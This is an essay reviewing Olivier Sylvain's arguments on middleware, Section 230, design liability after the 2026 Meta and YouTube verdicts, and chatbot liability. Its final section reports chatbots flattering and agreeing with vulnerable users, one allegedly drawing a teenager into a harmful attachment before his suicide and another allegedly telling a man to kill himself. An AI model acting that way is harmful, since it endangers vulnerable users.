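Block Party shows both the appeal and the weakness of the idea. Its creator, the software developer Tracy Chou, received constant harassment on Twitter. She could block a person who sent a death threat, but Twitter had no easy way to block everyone who had liked or shared the threat. Block Party did that through Twitter's API. After Elon Musk bought Twitter and sharply raised the price of API access, Block Party lost the feature it was built around. It now checks people's privacy settings and recommends safer ones.

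In *Middleware and the Illusory Promise of End-User Control*, Sylvain (2024) calls the campaign for middleware "laudable but mostly speculative and inapposite". The article is in the September 2024 issue of the *ANNALS of the American Academy of Political and Social Science*, but the journal published it online in December 2025. Sylvain argues that middleware depends on the failed theory that consumers can control what happens to them online. He also thinks it distracts reformers from enforceable limits on commercial surveillance and on how companies design their services.

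The charge that middleware is speculative is the easier one to answer. Ethan Zuckerman, who studies public policy and the internet at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, and Isaac Brickman replied in the same issue. Their reply, *Improving Social Media with Middleware* (2025), draws on working products that Brickman had catalogued in *A Taxonomy of Middleware* (2025). One is Tournesol, whose users compare YouTube videos in pairs to generate recommendations that appear on YouTube through a browser extension. Another, Redact, deletes a person's old posts across several platforms.

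These tools exist, but that doesn't show there is a popular market in alternative feeds. One of the most widely used products they describe, Reports+, has 339,000 ratings in Apple's app store and offers to tell Instagram users who has viewed their profiles. Some people have warned that it collects users' login details.

"Inapposite" is the more serious charge. A person who installs Tournesol sees different suggestions, but YouTube still runs the site, collects data about its viewers and earns its money from advertising. People who never install anything get no benefit. Sylvain made this argument to Zuckerman at a Knight Institute event, which Tyler (2026) reported in *A Conversation on Middleware and User Control*. He said there was "a structural problem that middleware does not answer", and that treating the user as the solution "doubles down on the problem we have now".

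Zuckerman called middleware "a partial, incomplete, imperfect solution". He pointed to the weekly screen-time reports on smartphones as a sign that people might manage their media use more deliberately if given the chance. This is weak evidence, because reading a report takes much less effort than choosing and maintaining software.

The written case is stronger. Dissatisfied users have little power over a platform because they can't take their friends with them if they leave, and they don't pay for the service. A working tool at least proves that a missing feature is possible. An early version of Gobo, a program from Zuckerman's laboratory, showed people why a post had appeared in their feed, and Facebook added a similar feature within a month. Zuckerman and Brickman doubt that Facebook copied it, but suspect that seeing it in use may have settled a debate inside the company.

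They also have a constitutional argument. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court indicated that the First Amendment protects much of what platforms do when they select and arrange posts. Laws that tell a company how to design its feed may be unconstitutional for that reason, whereas a tool that a user chooses to install involves no government decision about speech. This is a problem for Sylvain's limits on design, but less so for limits on data collection, which apply before a platform ranks any posts.

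But middleware also needs government help. Zuckerman and Brickman want large platforms to maintain an API at a price reasonably related to its cost. If deleting an account costs the platform a hundredth of a cent, the platform should not be able to charge a developer a dollar. They also want people to have access to everything posted by the accounts they follow, before the platform filters it. And they want legal protection for tools that improve privacy, help blind or deaf users, or let people choose their own recommendations. The FTC would police these tools under its ordinary power over unfair and deceptive practices.

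Some tools would be difficult cases for it. Grayjay, for example, gathers videos from eight platforms into one feed and removes YouTube's advertisements, which pleases viewers but takes income from the videos' creators. Zuckerman and Brickman think policymakers should be sceptical of a product that uses creators' work without their consent.

Privacy is an even harder problem, because opening a platform to outside software gives that software access to data. In the Cambridge Analytica scandal, a personality quiz on Facebook collected information on 87 million people for use in political advertising. Only about 270,000 of them had installed it, and the rest were mostly their friends. Middleware raises the problem of consent again, because software that reads someone's feed also reads the posts of people who never agreed to it.

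Daphne Keller, who had criticised Sylvain's 2018 essay, and Richard Reisman of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, argued for middleware at the same Knight event. They valued it because it moves control to users without inviting the government to intervene directly in speech. The foundation's *Enabling a Thriving Middleware Market* (2025) had argued that people should be able to mix tools from several providers. But both speakers accepted that little of this will happen unless platforms are willing, or required, to let outside software in.

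Keller's wider position is closer to Sylvain's than it appears in the debate. At a Senate hearing covered in Tech Policy Press' *Transcript Senate Commerce Hearing on 30 Years of Section 230*, Keller said she had yet to see a change to Section 230 that would improve it, and urged Congress to consider privacy protections or measures to support middleware. Farid Johnson, who worked with Sylvain at Knight, wanted both, and said that if Congress did change Section 230, it should make the immunity depend on meeting privacy and transparency standards.

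In his 2020 testimony, Sylvain praised user controls, saying that Facebook and Twitter had "sensibly developed tools" that let people limit how trolls and bigots entered their conversations. His only doubt was whether such efforts were enough, which is close to what Zuckerman now says about middleware.

The Knight Institute has gone to court on behalf of Zuckerman, who wants to release a new version of Unfollow Everything, a tool that empties a person's Facebook feed by automatically unfollowing every friend and page. He asked a federal court to stop Meta from blocking it, citing a passage in Section 230 that encourages technology giving users control over what they receive. The court told him he could return once he had working code. Even if he wins, Meta could still withhold the API functions he needs or obscure its own code.

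## What does his 2026 book propose for social media and AI?

Sylvain brought together his arguments about liability, consent and user control in *Reclaiming the Internet*, a 192-page book for general readers that Columbia Global Reports published on March 17, 2026. Some booksellers and a New Books Network podcast page list the same book as *Recovering the Internet*. He argues that a few companies came to control the internet because lawmakers and judges excused them from duties that other businesses have. "The fatal error is ours", he told Andrew Keen in Keen On's *How to Reclaim the Internet*, and by "ours" he meant mainly Congress.

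### From free-market ideas to endless scrolling

In 1996, John Perry Barlow, an internet enthusiast and lyricist for the Grateful Dead, declared that governments had no authority in cyberspace. Other enthusiasts of the 1990s held that the internet could thrive only if developers were free to innovate without the usual legal duties. Sylvain considers these ideas "fanciful" but thinks they inspired two sweeping legal protections, according to the announcement of IIID's *Reclaiming the Internet*, a talk scheduled for November 2026.

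Section 230 was one. The other was the Supreme Court's decision in *Reno v. ACLU* (1997), which gave online speech the same strong First Amendment protection as print. Justice John Paul Stevens compared the web to a vast library and its users to pamphleteers. Sylvain thinks Stevens adopted all of Barlow's picture, though he admits in TWiT's *Intelligent Machines 876 transcript* (2026) that he also found it exciting at the time. In his view, the enthusiasts failed to see how much more the people running the servers would know than the people using them.

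Companies with these protections could build services to hold people's attention, sell it to advertisers, and rarely have to defend the results in court. Sylvain attributes many harms to this business model, including compulsive use, misinformation and deaths from dangerous TikTok challenges. One of his starkest examples is Armslist, a website for buying and selling guns. A domestic abuser who could not lawfully own a gun got one through the site and killed his wife. Armslist won the resulting lawsuit under Section 230 because a user had written the listing.

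Sylvain says that only the gun industry has comparable legal protection, and he has invited corrections. Vaccine makers are a counterexample, since a 1986 statute bars claims that a vaccine's design was defective. But that statute also set up a fund to compensate people injured by vaccines, while Section 230 provides no such compensation for victims.

It is harder to know what the internet would have looked like without the immunity. Jeff Jarvis, a journalism professor who once ran the websites of a newspaper chain, told Sylvain that the chain would never have opened forums if it had been liable for readers' posts. Sylvain replied that companies would have found ways to manage the risk because there was so much money to be made, but he called this a hunch. His hunch is plausible for Facebook but much less so for a newspaper's comment section, which earns little and is easy to close.

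Jarvis also pointed out that under the old mass media most people could not speak publicly. Sylvain agreed that the internet had changed much for the better. But he noted that broadcasters, who had similar power over their audiences, needed licences and had obligations to the public, and that internet companies have never faced equivalent requirements.

### What the remedies would do to autoplay

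Sylvain wants to narrow Section 230 rather than abolish it. He also wants to limit what companies do with data and hold them to safety standards like those for cars, toys and food. The data limits are data minimisation and purpose limitation, which bars companies from using data collected for one purpose for another. Together they would let a company collect and use only the data that fits the service a customer signed up for.

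Autoplay, which starts another video when one ends, is a useful test. Suppose a 14-year-old watches a football clip on YouTube at 11 p.m., and autoplay keeps her watching until 1 a.m.

- **Data minimisation** would let YouTube record what it needs to play and suggest videos, such as the clips she has finished. It could not also collect her location or contacts without a need for them.
- **Purpose limitation** would let YouTube use her viewing history to pick the next clip, but not to build an advertising profile of her.
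- **A product-safety duty** would require YouTube to find out whether autoplay keeps children awake and to do something about it if so. It might turn the feature off by default for teenagers, or stop it at night.
- **A narrower Section 230** would let her family sue if YouTube knew about the harm and ignored it. YouTube could not end the case simply by pointing out that other people had made the videos.

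None of these remedies bans autoplay. Sylvain expects the data limits to weaken the incentive to make services addictive, because a company would earn less from each extra hour of watching. But YouTube could still show the girl an advertisement for football boots because she is watching football, without knowing anything else about her, and it would still earn more from two hours of viewing than from ten minutes. It could also justify collecting a good deal of data by defining its purpose broadly, as "personalised entertainment" for example. The data limits would therefore reduce profiling more than autoplay, and curbing autoplay would depend mainly on the safety duty.

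That duty may not need a new statute. Sylvain views the Kids Online Safety Act favorably, a bill that would require platforms to take care to prevent certain harms to minors. But he points out that negligence law already holds businesses liable for harm they could foresee.

There is little independent criticism of these proposals. Kirkus Reviews, a book trade magazine, praised the book's "clarity and common sense". Keen found it persuasive but too optimistic about human nature for his taste, and disclosed that his wife runs litigation at Google. The publisher's other praise comes from endorsers, several of whom have ties to Sylvain. These include Jameel Jaffer, who directs the Knight Institute, and Barry Lynn, who runs the Open Markets Institute, which Sylvain has advised.

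### Two juries in one week

Juries in two states decided cases about the design of social media about a week after the book came out.

New Mexico's attorney general accused Meta of running services on which sexual predators could easily find children, and of using features such as endless scrolling and autoplay to keep young people online. A jury returned a $375 million verdict against Meta. In August, a judge ordered the company to pay over half a billion dollars more and to adopt safety measures, as Radsch (2026) reported in *Courts Find Platforms Addictive and Dangerous by Design*.

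The California case concerned one young woman, known in court as K.G.M. On March 25, a Los Angeles jury found that Meta and Google's YouTube had negligently designed services that encourage compulsive use and had failed to warn users of the risks, and that this had contributed to her depression and anxiety. The jury awarded her about $6 million, most of it from Meta, according to American University's *What Does the Meta and YouTube Ruling Mean for the Future* (2026).

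The judge in Los Angeles had told jurors to hold the companies liable only for harm from the design or operation of their services. The features in dispute included Instagram's infinite scroll and YouTube's autoplay. AEI's *Why the Feel-Good K.G.M. Social Media Verdict Is Troubling* treats the focus on design as a way for the plaintiff's lawyers to dodge both Section 230 and the First Amendment. Sylvain had been asking courts to separate design from content since 2018.

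Hendrix reported that he welcomed both verdicts. In June, he made a more limited claim about them. He was not sure that a company should be liable for an algorithm's recommendation in any given case, but he objected that Section 230 had long kept courts from even considering the question. He gave the most weight to internal Facebook research that linked the company's services to harm among teenage girls. He also expected the companies to appeal and argue that Section 230 protected them.

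*Everyone Cheering The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Against Meta*, an article on Mike Masnick's website Techdirt, made the main argument against the verdicts, which is that autoplay and infinite scroll do nothing without videos and posts that people want to see. Eric Goldman, a law professor quoted in the article, thinks the line between a company's design choices and its decisions about how to publish other people's content is "illusory". If he is right, a plaintiff can turn almost any complaint about content into a design claim by suing over how the service displayed it.

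A feature may have an effect of its own even though Goldman is right that features and content overlap. YouTube could offer the same videos to two groups of teenagers, with autoplay on for one group and off for the other, and compare how long they watch. Any difference would come from autoplay. His objection is stronger for recommendations, because an algorithm that promotes videos about extreme dieting does harm mainly through what the videos contain. It is also difficult to show that a feature made a particular teenager ill, rather than the content or something else in the teenager's life.

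Damages also leave a company unsure what it may build next. Shahi, Shelby and Monsivais argue in *After Liability* (2026) that the verdicts are not a regulatory fix. The New Mexico order is closer to one because it requires specific changes, but it came from one judge in one state.

In August 2026, the Ninth Circuit ruled that Section 230 is a defence to liability, not an immunity from suit. The difference matters most when a trial judge refuses to dismiss a case, because immunity from suit is meant to spare a company the trial and so usually lets it appeal at once. Under the ruling, judges can still dismiss weak claims at the start, but a company that fails to get a case dismissed will usually have to hand over internal documents, and perhaps go through a trial, before it can appeal. This is close to what Sylvain wanted in 2021, when he argued that cases about targeted advertising should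 at least reach discovery.

### Can a small forum afford a day in court?

Masnick sees this kind of delay as a serious danger. He has long argued that Section 230 is valuable mainly because it ends weak lawsuits early. Many of the companies it protects would win anyway under the First Amendment, but they might go broke doing so.

He has been through something similar. In 2017 Shiva Ayyadurai, an entrepreneur who says he invented email, sued Techdirt for $15 million over articles that disputed the claim. Section 230 did not cover Techdirt's own articles, so the site relied on the First Amendment. A judge dismissed the defamation claims within the year, but the dispute continued on appeal until the two sides settled in 2019.

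Cory Doctorow, the writer who coined the word "enshittification" for the way platforms get worse as they squeeze users for profit, agrees with much of Sylvain's diagnosis. But he thinks weakening Section 230 would hurt small communities most. Facebook can pay for lawyers and thousands of moderators, whereas a forum run by volunteers would have to close, and its members might well end up on Facebook. Facebook's own position gives this some support, since Mark Zuckerberg told Congress in 2021 that he was open to making the immunity conditional on having systems to remove unlawful content.

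Masnick was answering people who cheered the verdicts, and Doctorow was discussing changes to Section 230 in general, so neither was replying directly to Sylvain's book. But Leo Laporte, who runs the podcast network TWiT, raised much the same objection with Sylvain in person. Laporte hosts a discussion forum, a chat room and a server for the social network Mastodon, and makes no money from them. He said some people would happily sue him just to shut them down, and that without Section 230 he would have to close them all.

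Sylvain was sympathetic, and said that if any services needed special protection, it was ones like Laporte's or Wikipedia. He added that small services would still have First Amendment protection, which the Supreme Court had read generously in *Moody v. NetChoice*. Laporte answered that he would have to go to court to claim it. Sylvain conceded that some services would be "chilled" and that he had never had to run a company. He still wanted to see what companies would build if they had a reason to prevent harm.

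Laporte had the stronger argument in that exchange, because a constitutional defence is little help to someone who can't pay a lawyer to make it. But the risk to him depends on which of Sylvain's proposals Congress or the courts adopt. A rule about harmful design would hardly affect him, because his Mastodon server has no advertising business and he doesn't design it to keep people scrolling. Sylvain's other proposal, to make services liable for unlawful content once they know about it, is a greater danger to him.

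Sylvain's model for that rule is the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), under which a site avoids liability for a user's copyright violation if it takes the material down after a complaint. He thinks the same approach could work for other harmful material. Laporte would not have to monitor every post, but he would have to judge every complaint and would have good reason to delete anything doubtful. Jarvis objected, as Keller had in 2018, that people already make false copyright claims. Sylvain accepted that people could abuse such systems, including the one under the Take It Down Act of 2025, which requires platforms to remove intimate images published without consent. He replied that ordinary businesses have always faced the risk of lawsuits, and that internet companies are the exception.

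That is a fair point about large companies. To protect small ones, Congress could apply the design duties only to companies above a certain size and leave Section 230 as it is for non-commercial services. Sylvain seemed open to such protection but did not describe how it would work. Platformer's *Can you have child safety and Section 230, too?* also argues that lawmakers can regulate design while protecting speech.

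### The same mistake with AI

Sylvain thinks lawmakers are hearing the arguments of the 1990s again, now about AI, as companies promise innovation and free speech and ask the government not to interfere. The legal position is different, however, because Section 230 may not cover answers that a chatbot composes itself. AI companies are therefore more likely to look for protection in the First Amendment or in a federal law that overrides state regulation.

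His main example of the harm is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued the company in 2024 after her 14-year-old son killed himself. She alleged that its chatbots, one of which imitated a character from *Game of Thrones*, had drawn him into a harmful attachment. The court refused the company's request to dismiss the case on First Amendment grounds. The parties later settled, as TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026) notes, so no jury decided whether the company was to blame.

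Keen's account of his interview with Sylvain includes a second death, that of a young man who allegedly killed himself after Google's Gemini chatbot told him to. According to Keen, Google also invoked the First Amendment.

Sylvain says that competition led companies to release chatbots that weren't ready, even though they knew harm was likely. He is especially concerned about sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to flatter and agree with users, which can be dangerous for someone who is vulnerable or losing touch with reality. But he does not think the developer is always responsible. When Jarvis compared an AI model to a printing press, whose maker cannot predict every use, Sylvain replied that courts should decide case by case whether the developer, the business that deploys the model or the user is liable. He said courts should also decide whether a company must design for rare cases.

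This leaves developers with little guidance, but the printing press is a poor comparison because a press does not respond to its reader. A chatbot developer can test how its product answers someone who talks about suicide and change the answers before release. If the developer found a problem in testing and released the chatbot anyway, Sylvain's standard of knowledge would apply fairly easily.

TechFreedom, a think tank that opposes most regulation of technology, fears that a government with power over the output of AI models would use that power to distort people's understanding of the world. Sylvain has reason to take this seriously, because he describes the current FCC's treatment of the broadcaster ABC as lawless and plainly unconstitutional, and a future safety regulator could abuse its power in the same way. A duty to test for dangerous responses to suicidal users is harder to abuse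 in this way than a duty to give accurate or balanced answers.

Companies have also invoked the First Amendment to defend AI that does not hold conversations. RealPage, which sells software that recommends rents to landlords, sued over a New York law restricting pricing algorithms and argued that its recommendations were protected speech. Critics say such software helps landlords fix prices. Sylvain (2025) discusses the case in *Why Trump's AI EO Will be DOA in Court*, an article about President Trump's December 2025 executive order against state AI laws.

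Congress had failed twice that year to pass a measure overriding those laws. The order instead directed the Justice Department to challenge the state laws in court and the FTC to issue a policy statement warning states not to make companies alter the "truthful outputs" of AI models. Sylvain predicted that both efforts would probably fail, because federal agencies cannot displace lawful state rules unless Congress has clearly given them the power. He cited *Gonzales v. Oregon* (2006), in which the Supreme Court stopped the Justice Department from using a federal drug law to block assisted suicide in Oregon.

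He also gave the order's opponents a weaker argument, that the FTC's power over deception is poorly suited to AI because a model's outputs are generally not falsifiable. That may be true of a recommended rent or a credit score, but a chatbot's answer about the date of an election can be proven false. His argument about the limits of agency power does not depend on this point.

Sylvain wants Congress to pass AI laws, and wants the states to stay free to act until it does. He is concerned about dangers to consumers: unfair pricing, deepfakes, delusion and self-harm. He did not discuss catastrophic risks, such as people losing control of advanced AI, in either the 2025 article or the TWiT interview.
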